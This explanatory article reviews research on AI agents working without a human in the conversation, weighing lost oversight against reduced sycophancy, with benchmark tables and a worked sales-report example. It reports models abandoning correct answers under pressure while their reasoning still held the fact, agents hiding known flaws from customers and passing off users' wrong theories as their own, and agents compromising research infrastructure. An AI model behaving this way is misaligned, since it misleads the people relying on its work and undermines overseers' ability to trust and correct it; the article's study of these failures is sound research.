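# AI agents that work without a human in the conversation: social pressure avoided, oversight lost

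## What changes when an agent stops talking to a person

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent follows an instruction through many steps, using the result of each to choose the next, until it has something to hand over, such as a repaired program or a finished report. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes the difference as one of delegation, since people give agents whole tasks rather than questions. The study, by OpenAI staff and contractors, draws on usage records from Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work.

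An agent's model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, gives the model its tools, permissions and memory, and passes messages between the model and people. The harness therefore largely determines how much conversation is possible. The same model can work in a window while someone watches every step, or run unwatched on a server overnight.

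A turn is one message from the user and all the work the agent does before it stops. The agent may stop because it has finished or has a question. The user may also interrupt the agent by stopping or redirecting it while it is working. An agent has a human in the loop when a person can approve, answer, stop or correct it during its work. In autonomous execution, by contrast, the agent works from an instruction to a result without any exchange with a person in between.

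Suppose a manager asks an agent for a quarterly sales report without saying whether the quarters are fiscal or calendar. This instruction is underspecified, meaning it lacks information needed to do the task correctly. The company's fiscal year starts in February, so its third quarter runs from August to October, a month later than the calendar one. A report on the wrong three months would look normal. The manager also mistakenly believes that last quarter's fall in sales comes from a currency conversion error, when the conversion is correct and the company sold less.

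### From chat to unattended work

In plain chat, the manager pastes in some figures, the model comments on them, and the manager does everything else. A more autonomous agent opens the sales database and builds the report itself, but asks permission before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, it needs permission to run commands, edit files or read anything outside the folder where it started. Users can also switch on auto-approve, which lets it act without asking each time. The index places Claude Code at levels one to four of its autonomy scale, because it behaves much like a chatbot in planning mode and can take many steps unaided under auto-approve.

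Auto-approve differs from autonomous execution, though the two are easy to confuse. Auto-approve removes the requests for permission but leaves the conversation open, so the agent can still ask what the manager meant by "quarterly", and the manager can still interrupt.

Much recorded use falls in this middle region, where people check in occasionally. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten actions, sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight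 when the user kept control of execution.

In the least interactive cases, the manager sends the request on Friday evening and finds a report on Monday, or a scheduled program sends the request and no person is involved. Much less is known about this kind of work. Anthropic left non-interactive use out of the study, although it described such use as a substantial share of activity, so the study's detailed findings are about people who talk to their agents.

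### How much agents now do alone

Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. By late August, Codex had 20 million weekly users, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网 that cites the head of Codex. More than one in ten users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes it hard to pay close attention to each one.

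OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), an article on OpenAI's November follow-up report, gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. Both figures add together the time of agents running in parallel, so they don't show how long any one agent worked without hearing from a person. Single stretches can be much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the typical Claude Code turn lasted under a minute, and even the extreme ones lasted only about three quarters of an hour.

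Completion rates are more informative than running time. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI's researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% of them without anyone stepping in in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may come from a better choice of tasks.

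The lengths are greater on benchmarks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The best models now finish tasks that would take a human about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. (The week is a measure of difficulty and indicates little about how long the agent runs.) Agents do less well on everyday work. Faisal relays an estimate by the investor Ramez Naam of how long a real task can be if the agent is to succeed four times in five. Using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published, Naam got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Some of that gap probably comes from the tasks themselves, since those in METR's original set have verifiable answers, while the manager's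 request does not even specify the months.

### Why models learn to agree

Conversation introduces its own distortion, sycophancy, in which a model favours what the user believes or wants to hear over what is correct. Much of it starts in training. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare or rate its answers, and developers train it to give more of the kind they preferred. Raters reward accuracy where they can recognise it, but they also tend to like answers that agree with them, and a high rating does not show whether accuracy or agreement earned it. Training therefore makes the model more inclined both to be right and to agree. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, reports that the standard diagnosis is reward misspecification: the training signal measures approval, while the developers wanted accuracy. "Sycophancy" here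 implies no motive, since most researchers now use the word for a pattern in what models write, whatever the cause.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though they differed considerably over which behaviours count. The most studied form is capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer or undoes correct work because a user objected. A slower form matters more for long jobs. Under steady pressure, a model can soften a correct assessment a little at each turn without reversing it in any single reply. In the sales report, "sales fell by 8%" might become "sales appear to have fallen", and then "reported sales fell, possibly for currency reasons".

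### Four things a message can carry

If the manager reads a draft halfway through the task, they may reply with a missing fact, such as that the quarters are fiscal, or correct a mistake, such as leaving out the online shop. They may tell the agent to stop because it is about to email the draft to the whole board. They may also apply social pressure, which is anything in a user's messages, such as insistence, blame or authority, that pushes a model to agree without giving it new evidence. For example, the manager might write that the fall is obviously a currency error, that they have already said so once, and that the agent should fix it.

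People often use the channel for the first two, at least in coding, where missing technical context and corrections top Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting. But the same words can be a correction or pressure. "That figure is wrong" is a correction if the figure is wrong, and otherwise it is pressure. Tone is a poor guide, since people can be rude and correct, so it helps more to consider who is in a position to know. The manager decides which quarters the report covers, so the manager's word settles that. The reason sales fell has to be checked against the company's records, and repeating the claim about currency adds no evidence for it. A good agent would defer on the quarters and check the currency claim, while a sycophantic one would defer on both.

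Closing the channel between the manager and the agent removes the manager's facts, corrections and commands to stop, along with the social pressure. The agent might look for the company's fiscal calendar in its files. If it finds none, it guesses, and reports on July to September when the manager wanted August to October. But it correctly writes that the company sold less, because nobody has pressed it to write anything else. (This protection is weaker if the manager put the currency theory in the original request, since the agent has then seen the claim from the start.) With the manager in the conversation, the report could easily have had the right months and the wrong explanation. Does the loss of facts, corrections and commands to stop outweigh the gain from avoiding pressure?

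### Two views of the lost turns

One view is that fewer human messages give an agent fewer chances to trade accuracy for approval. When an agent gives in, the concession affects its later work. If a user mistakenly reports a currency error in a spreadsheet, for example, the agent may edit the spreadsheet to remove it, draw a chart from the edited spreadsheet, and write a summary from the chart. An agent that receives one instruction and then only data and test results has no one objecting to its work along the way.

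This view seems to have no prominent advocate. It is an inference from research on sycophancy, and Ye and colleagues do not draw it in their review of much of that research. They also report that models adjust their answers to leading questions even when no user pushes back. This is a reason for caution, because a single opening instruction can contain a leading question.

The companies that build agents argue instead that people catch errors in these same turns. Anthropic holds that effective oversight requires being "in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. It trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI wrote in September that agents still need significant human steering, especially as tasks grow more complex. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human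 intervention.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts interventions in tasks that succeeded, but nobody knows how many of those tasks would have succeeded if the researcher had not intervened. Some of the interventions may have come from impatience, and a few may have made the result worse.

Anthropic's session data give slightly more direct evidence about whether human correction helps. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 4% of those with novice users ended in verified success, compared with 15% of those with expert users, after adjustment for the kind of work, the value of the task and some other differences. The gap is relevant to correction because the classifier rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude the user. But it also rated expertise by how precisely users framed their directions, and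 precise directions also help an agent that works alone.

Another reason to keep people within reach is to limit the damage agents can do. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran the software environments used for training. A sales report that covers the wrong months can be corrected days later, but some actions have to be stopped quickly. In those cases, the ability to stop an agent may matter more than any corrections to its writing.

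Where only the quality of the work is at stake, the disagreement comes down to rates. Suppose a fraction *p* of a person's objections are right. The agent accepts a fraction *a* of the right ones, each of which improves the result by *g*, and a fraction *s* of the wrong ones, each of which damages it by *h*. Before counting the person's time, hearing objections pays when

*a* × *p* × *g* > *s* × (1 − *p*) × *h*.

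An agent that always gives way has *a* = *s* = 1. Suppose right and wrong objections matter equally. If the manager is right nine times in ten, removing the manager loses nine good corrections for every bad one it prevents. If the manager is right three times in ten, the same agent does better without the manager. An agent that could tell right objections from wrong ones would have a high *a* and a low *s*, and it would benefit from talking to either manager.

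## How a user in the conversation changes a model's answers

The case for letting an agent work without a human in the conversation depends on how readily the agent accepts wrong objections. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A simulated user asks a question that assumes weight sensors in the road detect cars waiting at traffic lights. The model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, correctly answers that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. The user keeps objecting, with bad arguments and no evidence. The model still holds its position firmly at the ninth turn but gives it up at the twelfth, when the user simply contradicts it.

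Many models write out their reasoning in a trace before they reply. In its trace for the twelfth turn, the model identified agreement as a lie and planned to add a correcting note, but the reply didn't contain one.

In nearly all experiments on capitulation, the user states a view or builds it into a question, the model answers, the user objects without evidence, and the model either changes its answer or keeps it. They differ in how long the user persists, how the user words the objection, and whether the model has anything to check the user's claim against.

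### Pressure and evidence

A good test has to distinguish giving in to pressure from updating on evidence. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model replies that a missed deadline does not establish intent. It should keep this answer if the lead merely insists, but change it if the lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose.

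Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who sends five messages and adapts them to the replies. Another model judged the transcripts. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was giving in to pressure, which happened in a third of the conversations on average. The models never refused to update on good evidence.

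These models readily accept well-supported corrections, but they also often give in when a user merely insists, and almost all their errors are of this second kind. The rates probably overstate how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers drafted two candidate versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed.

### Counting the harmful changes

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies measure sycophancy with a single flip rate, the share of answers that change after an objection. This rate counts both good and bad changes. The harmful capitulation rate, the share of all trials in which the answer goes from right to wrong after an objection, is more informative.

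Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. After every answer, whatever it is, the user writes "I think you're wrong." The model abandons 18 of its 60 right answers and corrects 6 of its 40 wrong ones. The flip rate is 24%, the harmful capitulation rate is 18%, and the helpful rate is 6%. Accuracy falls from 60% to 48%, because

accuracy after = accuracy before − harmful rate + helpful rate.

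The example also gives values for the inequality at the end of the previous section. The model accepts 18 of 60 wrong objections, so *s* is 30%, and 6 of 40 right ones, so *a* is 15%. This user objects to everything and is therefore right only 40% of the time. If *a* and *s* stayed the same, and right and wrong objections mattered equally, the objections would do more good than harm once the user was right more than two-thirds of the time. A harmful capitulation rate measured with a user who objects to everything therefore shows how easily a model yields, but not whether a particular supervisor would help or harm.

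Models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the user, and a careful study has to exclude them. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* does this by asking each question twice, once on its own and once with a user's wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that the model gets wrong both times cancel out, leaving the answers that the user's belief changed.

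### What persistence does

Tang and colleagues built their benchmark to test how models respond when a user keeps arguing. It has 100 questions that rest on a false premise, like the one about traffic lights, and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A model plays the user for up to 25 turns. It must make a new argument each turn, chosen from a list of 23 fallacies and plain disagreement, and it may never concede. After each reply, a judge scores how firmly the tested model still holds the correct position. A collapse means the tested model asserts the user's premise as a general truth in its own voice, so partial concessions do not count.

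| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-premise figures include questions on which the model failed to state the correct position at the start, between 2% and 8% depending on the model. Those failures reflect gaps in knowledge. In the remaining cases, the model first stated the correct position and then gave in to the user.

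Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and a typical Claude Code session has about four, so the turn-5 figures are closer to ordinary use. But even those come from tests in which the user spends every message on the same dispute. The user's skill matters too. When a fixed script replaced the adaptive user, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false premises by turn 5, compared with 50% under the full protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 played both the user and the judge and was also one of the tested models, which may have affected its score. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

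Models resisted pressure to endorse stereotypes better than pressure to accept factual errors. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers explicitly penalise models in training for endorsing stereotypes, but do nothing comparable to teach them to defend ordinary facts against a stubborn person. If that is right, developers can train models to resist pressure, but have so far done so only where the harm was obvious.

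In 83% of the false-premise collapses that Tang and colleagues could examine for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reasoning trace still contained the correct fact when the model gave it up. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share was half. This shows that the models usually didn't collapse for lack of knowledge, so a model with more knowledge would not necessarily hold out better. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user, but the traces can't establish this because they are not a complete record of what produced the reply.

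Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often, on 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 22% of the turns with plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

A simple instruction can prevent much of this sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or the harness supplies) telling the models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64% to 7%. But Gemini also became colder, and its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42% in a separate set of scenarios about acknowledging a person's feelings and choices. This seems a minor drawback for an agent correcting a spreadsheet. The lower failure rates also weaken the argument for removing the person, because a few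 lines in the harness may remove most of the sycophancy while leaving the person free to correct the agent. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test the instruction during agent work, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well there.

### Wording and timing

A user's phrasing alone can change a model's answer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, took yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine and rewrote each one as a statement with the same content. In their paper, *Ask Don't Tell*, the questions drew almost no sycophancy from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the institute's sycophancy scale. The models agreed more as the user expressed more certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced". They also agreed more when the user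 stated a belief in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to "the user".

The same researchers had models turn the user's statement into a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the models not to be sycophantic. The sales manager from the previous section could do the same by asking "Did a currency error cause the fall?" instead of saying that one did. However, the AISI prompts had no factually correct answers, so the study measured one-sidedness and flattery rather than mistakes.

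The order of the effects changes when questions have correct answers. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then supplied a wrong answer in five different ways. When the wrong answer came in the opening prompt, models adopted it 58% of the time on average if it was simply stated, and about 24% of the time if it was expressed with conviction. AISI found the opposite order. One possible explanation is that models treat a bare statement as information about the problem, whereas "I am convinced" marks the claim as somebody's opinion. A strong opinion may have more influence on open questions about a person's life, where answers are mostly a matter of opinion.

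Islam and colleagues also varied when the wrong claim appeared, placing it either in the opening prompt or in a second message after the model had answered. This timing matters more for autonomous execution. If live pressure were the main danger, the claim should have done more harm in the second message than in the first.

| Model | Wrong claim in the opening prompt | Wrong claim after the model's answer |
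|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37% | 11% |

The figures are the average shares of answers that changed to the user's wrong one. Claude and Gemini were more vulnerable when the user objected after they had answered than when the first message contained the wrong claim. GPT-5.4 Mini was about equally vulnerable either way, and Grok was far less vulnerable once it had given an answer. An agent that works alone doesn't face later objections, but it still reads the initial instruction. On these figures, how much working alone protects it depends heavily on the model, and for Grok an unexamined claim in the instruction is much the larger risk.

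### History, memory and sheer length

Most of these tests start from an empty conversation, but real users have a chat history. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without a student's chat history in the context. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply that found no fault with that person counted as sycophantic.

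Conversation history raised the share of sycophantic replies by 25 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout, 12 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 in GPT 4.1 Mini and 2 in Claude Sonnet 4. Short memory profiles distilled from the same histories raised it much more in three of these models, by 45 points in Gemini, 33 in Claude and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for part of the increase. Neither the histories nor the profiles made a significant difference to GPT 5.1.

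Text about the user that was already in the context influenced the replies, even though none of the students had argued with the models about these dilemmas. A harness with a memory can add the same text to the context of an agent that runs overnight.

As a further control, Jain and colleagues filled the context with conversations of the same length about factual questions and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student. The share of sycophantic replies still rose, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Social pressure cannot explain the rise, because the filler contained no insistence, blame or authority. Longer contexts seem to make some models worse at the task, and on these dilemmas a worse answer can mean missing what the person did wrong. Llama 4 Scout's replies turned into nonsense with more than half of the filler contexts and 38% of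 the real histories, and the researchers left those cases out.

Loss of accuracy in a long conversation is therefore distinct from capitulation, although both get worse as the turns add up. Even when the user is polite and correct, relevant facts can end up scattered over many messages, and an early wrong guess stays in the context and affects later answers. If the sales manager mentions the fiscal year in the second message and the online shop in the ninth, the agent may lose track of one of them even though nobody pressured it.

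An agent that works alone for hours avoids a user's objections, but its context still fills with file contents, test results and its own earlier text. Separating the effect of objections from the effect of length requires a neutral conversation as long as the hostile one. Tang and colleagues varied the simulated user's skill and tactics but report no such comparison, so some of the rise between turn 5 and turn 25 could come from length. Length probably explains little of it, since a collapse requires the model to adopt the user's particular error, which length alone would be unlikely to cause.

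### When the model can check

An agent has an advantage over a chatbot when a user disputes its answer, because it can often check its sources again. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested whether this helps. They used Finance Agent, a benchmark in which a model searches company filings with tools and calculates an answer from them. After the model answered, a user rejected the answer and either asked for another attempt or proposed a specific wrong answer. The researchers report "low to modest drops in performance", in contrast to larger effects in earlier studies.

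Some models lose little or no accuracy when a user objects to their answers, but others lose a lot when the user suggests a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 scored 67% before any objection, 67% after a plain rejection and 69% after a wrong suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only two points after a plain rejection but fell from 65% to 44% after a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 62% to 36% and Kimi K2 Thinking from 50% to 22%. Averaged over all eight models, accuracy fell from 52% to 44% after a plain rejection and to 37%, a drop of 15 points, after a wrong suggestion.

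These are also net figures. A model can correct a wrong answer on its second attempt, so its score can stay steady while harmful and helpful changes cancel out. GPT-5.2's result shows that the objections did it no harm overall, which is what matters for the finished work, but it may still have given in to some of them.

Access to the filings evidently did not protect every model, since all eight had the same tools. It may have let the better ones keep their answers when challenged, because they could check an objection against the filing instead of only arguing about it. The study did not test this explanation directly.

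For GPT-5.2 at least, background notes about what the user would like did more harm than a user saying that the answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues wrote notes on the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer. With these notes in the prompt, Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy on Finance Agent fell from 50% to 12% and GPT-5.2's from 67% to 52%, while Claude Opus 4.5's did not change. When similar notes came through a memory tool instead, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, Opus 54% and Kimi 16%. The models rarely mentioned the influence (GPT-5.2 did in 2% of the memory-tool cases and Opus in none), so a person reading the results afterwards would have had little sign of it.

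### Do oversight loops breed agreement?

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) makes the most direct argument against keeping people in the loop. It argues that at every checkpoint where a person can question an agent, the agent may drift toward agreement, so systems designed for human oversight may produce the deference that makes oversight worthless. If the argument holds, autonomous execution has an advantage that better supervision could not easily match.

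In the experiment, six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was truthful or deceptive. Half the reviews were genuine and half were invented. There were four conditions: the models judged once, were asked "Are you sure?" after judging, were told after judging that the user believed the opposite, or listed reasons for and against before judging again. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of the answers, while telling the models that the user believed the opposite changed between 15.5% and 34%. On average, 19.4% of the trials in which the user disagreed went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right.

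These figures do not match the accuracy that Jittham reports. Average accuracy before the contradiction was 60.4%. Subtracting the harmful changes and adding the helpful ones gives 47.1%, a loss of 13.3 points, but the paper reports a loss of 6.3. The figures conflict for all six models. For DeepSeek V3, the changed answers imply a loss of 21 points, but the reported loss is 7. Different handling of refusals and unclear replies cannot explain the gap, because fewer than 2% of responses needed special treatment.

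DeepSeek V3's results are odd in another way. It initially classified 51.5% of the reviews correctly, which is about chance. A model that cannot tell real reviews from invented ones also cannot tell which of its answers are right, so contradicting it should change right and wrong answers about equally often. But the reported rates are 27.5% for harmful changes and 6.5% for helpful ones. The changed answers were probably miscounted, and until someone finds the error, it is safer to rely only on the direction of the result, which is a drop in accuracy on either set of figures.

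Even if corrected, these numbers might not support the claim about oversight. The simulated user contradicted every answer, and the models were right about 60% of the time, so the user was wrong about 60% of the time. That is a much higher error rate than most people would accept in a supervisor. A supervisor who objected only to mistakes could have caused only helpful changes.

Average accuracy also fell by about 3.5 points when the models listed reasons for and against, even though no user disagreed with them. That is more than half of the loss that Jittham reports for contradiction. Some of the decline therefore seems to come from reconsidering a difficult judgment, whoever prompts it. An agent that reviews its own work in a loop would be exposed to this effect without any person present.

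The setting also differs from agent work, since the models had no tools or files and could consult only the review itself. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jittham suggests that real agents would show a larger effect but allows that their additional abilities might partly counteract it. GPT-5.2's steadiness on the financial questions is some evidence for the second possibility, although the weaker models' results in the same study point the other way.

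A supervisor who writes "Are you sure?" out of habit may unintentionally lead a model to change a correct answer. Jittham proposes that people who challenge a system should say whether they are correcting a fact or expressing a preference, which would at least help the model treat the two differently.

### What agreement does to the person

An agreeable model also changes the judgment of the person who is supposed to check it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The researchers had set the model either to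 affirm what the person had done or not to.

People who received agreement became more convinced they had been in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined ones. They were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment. Some described models that merely echoed them as "objective" or "fair".

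These percentages come from experiments on personal conflicts and may not apply to the supervision of agents. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested a more similar situation. In the study, 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, the students were less likely to give up their mistaken beliefs, followed unhelpful advice more often, and did significantly worse at the repairs. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between them. Unlike the participants in the experiments on personal conflicts, the students did not prefer the agreeable chatbot, but for a supervisor, failing to notice this behavior may be as bad as preferring it.

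If the sales manager insists on a currency error and the report confirms it, the manager loses a chance to find out about the fall in sales. The manager is also likely to be surer of the theory next quarter and to object more confidently when a report contradicts it. In the inequality from the previous section, *p*, the share of a person's objections that are right, would then fall as the conversations went on. A model that doesn't give in protects its current work and, to some extent, the quality of later objections. An agent that works alone avoids giving in during the job, but this doesn't help a manager who never reads the part of the report that contradicts the theory.

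## Which biases remain when nobody is talking to the agent

Besides its instructions, an agent that works alone may read notes from earlier conversations, messages from other agents and the results of automatic tests. Any of these can lead it away from the correct answer, much as an insistent user can. Removing the human from the conversation therefore prevents only the bias that a user would introduce while the agent works.

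### A wrong suggestion in the instruction

Suppose the sales manager sends the request on Friday evening, adds "I think last quarter's fall is a currency conversion error", and goes home. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures how much damage such a sentence does. It is named after the "XY problem", in which a person asks for help with an attempted solution, X, when the real problem is Y. For instance, a driver with a rattling engine might ask how to install a louder stereo.

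Wu and colleagues took existing benchmarks and added a wrong suggestion to each task without changing the files, tools or tests. For most of the benchmarks, a model wrote the suggestion after seeing the correct solution. The suggestion had to start with "I think", sound confident, and point to something that would fail if the agent followed it, such as the wrong file or the wrong cause. Because the suggestion is only an opinion, the original request stays valid, and an agent can ignore the suggestion without disobeying anyone.

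The study reports the relative change in the score:

relative change = (score with the suggestion − score without it) ÷ score without it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved 60 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. With the suggestions added, it solved 32, a relative change of (32 − 60) ÷ 60, or −47%.

In the τ²-bench benchmark, the agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, who makes the wrong suggestion in conversation. In Terminal-Bench and the two SWE-bench versions, where the agent repairs real software, it gets one instruction and then works to the end without hearing from anyone.

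| Model | τ²-bench (dialogue) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −26% | −11% | −31% | −47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −37% | −9% | −20% | −34% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −26% | −11% | +2% | −20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −11% | −16% | −16% | −9% |
| GPT 5.5 | −23% | −20% | −17% | −24% |

Wrong suggestions caused an average drop of 25% in dialogue, 13% and 16% on the two software-repair benchmarks, and 27% on Terminal-Bench. They therefore do harm even without a conversation, and for Claude Opus 4.8 they did more harm in software repair than in dialogue.

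Wu and colleagues also report larger drops on tasks that a model had solved without the suggestion. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 failed a quarter of these tasks when given the suggestion. This measure probably overstates the effect, although they regard it as the purer one. Agents don't solve the same tasks on every attempt, so a model would fail some of these tasks on a second run even without the suggestion.

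*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) also tests models with a single message. It contains 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, each altered to ask for a proof of something false. GPT-5 did best of the eleven models, all from 2025, but still produced a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time. DeepSeek V3.1 did so 70% of the time. On the problems that call for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version in 21% of cases where it could solve the original problem and 47% where it couldn't. Much of what looks like deference may therefore be a failure to notice the error.

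### How much the conversation adds

XYEval comes close to comparing work with and without a conversation, because the same five models face wrong suggestions in both settings, but the settings also differ in other ways. Human experts wrote the six stock suggestions for τ²-bench, such as upgrading to business class or cancelling the order, whereas a model tailored each coding suggestion to make the code fail its tests. The simulated customer also backs down as soon as the agent objects. A coding agent can run the program to see whether an idea works, while a customer-service agent that wrongly cancels an order may be unable to undo it.

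On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. This difference may account for some of Gemini's larger losses.

The kind of task also matters. Within τ²-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 48% of its score with airline customers and 3% with telephone customers. Both tasks are conversations, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between any two benchmark averages, so the table can't show how much a conversation adds to the harm of a wrong suggestion.

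In a further experiment in the same study, Wu and colleagues kept the τ²-bench tasks and suggestions but told the customer to hold out until the agent had fully explained why the suggestion would not help. The average drop across three Gemini models and the three businesses grew from about 30% to about 32%, so nearly all of it came from making the suggestion at all. The researchers describe the increase as a further loss, but it is small. In the airline tasks, the largest difference was two tasks out of 50.

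This customer was much easier to deal with than the simulated user in Tang and colleagues' experiments, who never conceded. The result therefore applies to people who insist for a while and then listen.

### Is it a wish to please?

An agent can follow a wrong suggestion without deferring to the person who made it. If a manager blames a currency error, a new employee would probably check the currency conversion first because the manager might know. Wu and colleagues had a model sort the passages in which agents went along with a suggestion. In 54% to 89% of them, depending on the model, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it, and in only 2% to 10% did it appeal to the user's authority.

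Agents also presented the user's suggestion as their own idea more often. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of relevant statements in which they did this more than doubled. One agent called the user's wrong theory its "gut feeling".

If agents mostly treat the suggestion as information, removing the user after the first message won't help much, because the agent still has the information. This fits Islam and colleagues' finding that, on image questions, models adopted a wrong answer more often when it was stated plainly than when it was stated with conviction.

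Some of the behaviour does look social, however. In τ²-bench, the agent's reasoning identified the flaw in the customer's idea, or the rule against it, in 92% of conversations on average. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on the Gemini model, the agent never told the customer. This fell to 15% to 26% when the customer insisted, perhaps because the customer's persistence gave the agent more occasions to speak. An agent working alone can only raise its doubts about the currency theory in the report, and if it leaves them out, the manager has no reason to suspect anything.

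### Warnings and tests

Pulipaka and colleagues found that one instruction to prioritise accuracy removed most sycophantic failures in conversation. A similar warning helps agents less. Wu and colleagues warned agents that users may suggest steps based on false beliefs and told them to evaluate all suggestions critically. On Terminal-Bench, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss from 47% to 18% and eliminated Gemini 3.7 Flash's 20% loss. In dialogue, the two models still lost 15% and 7%. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11% with or without the warning.

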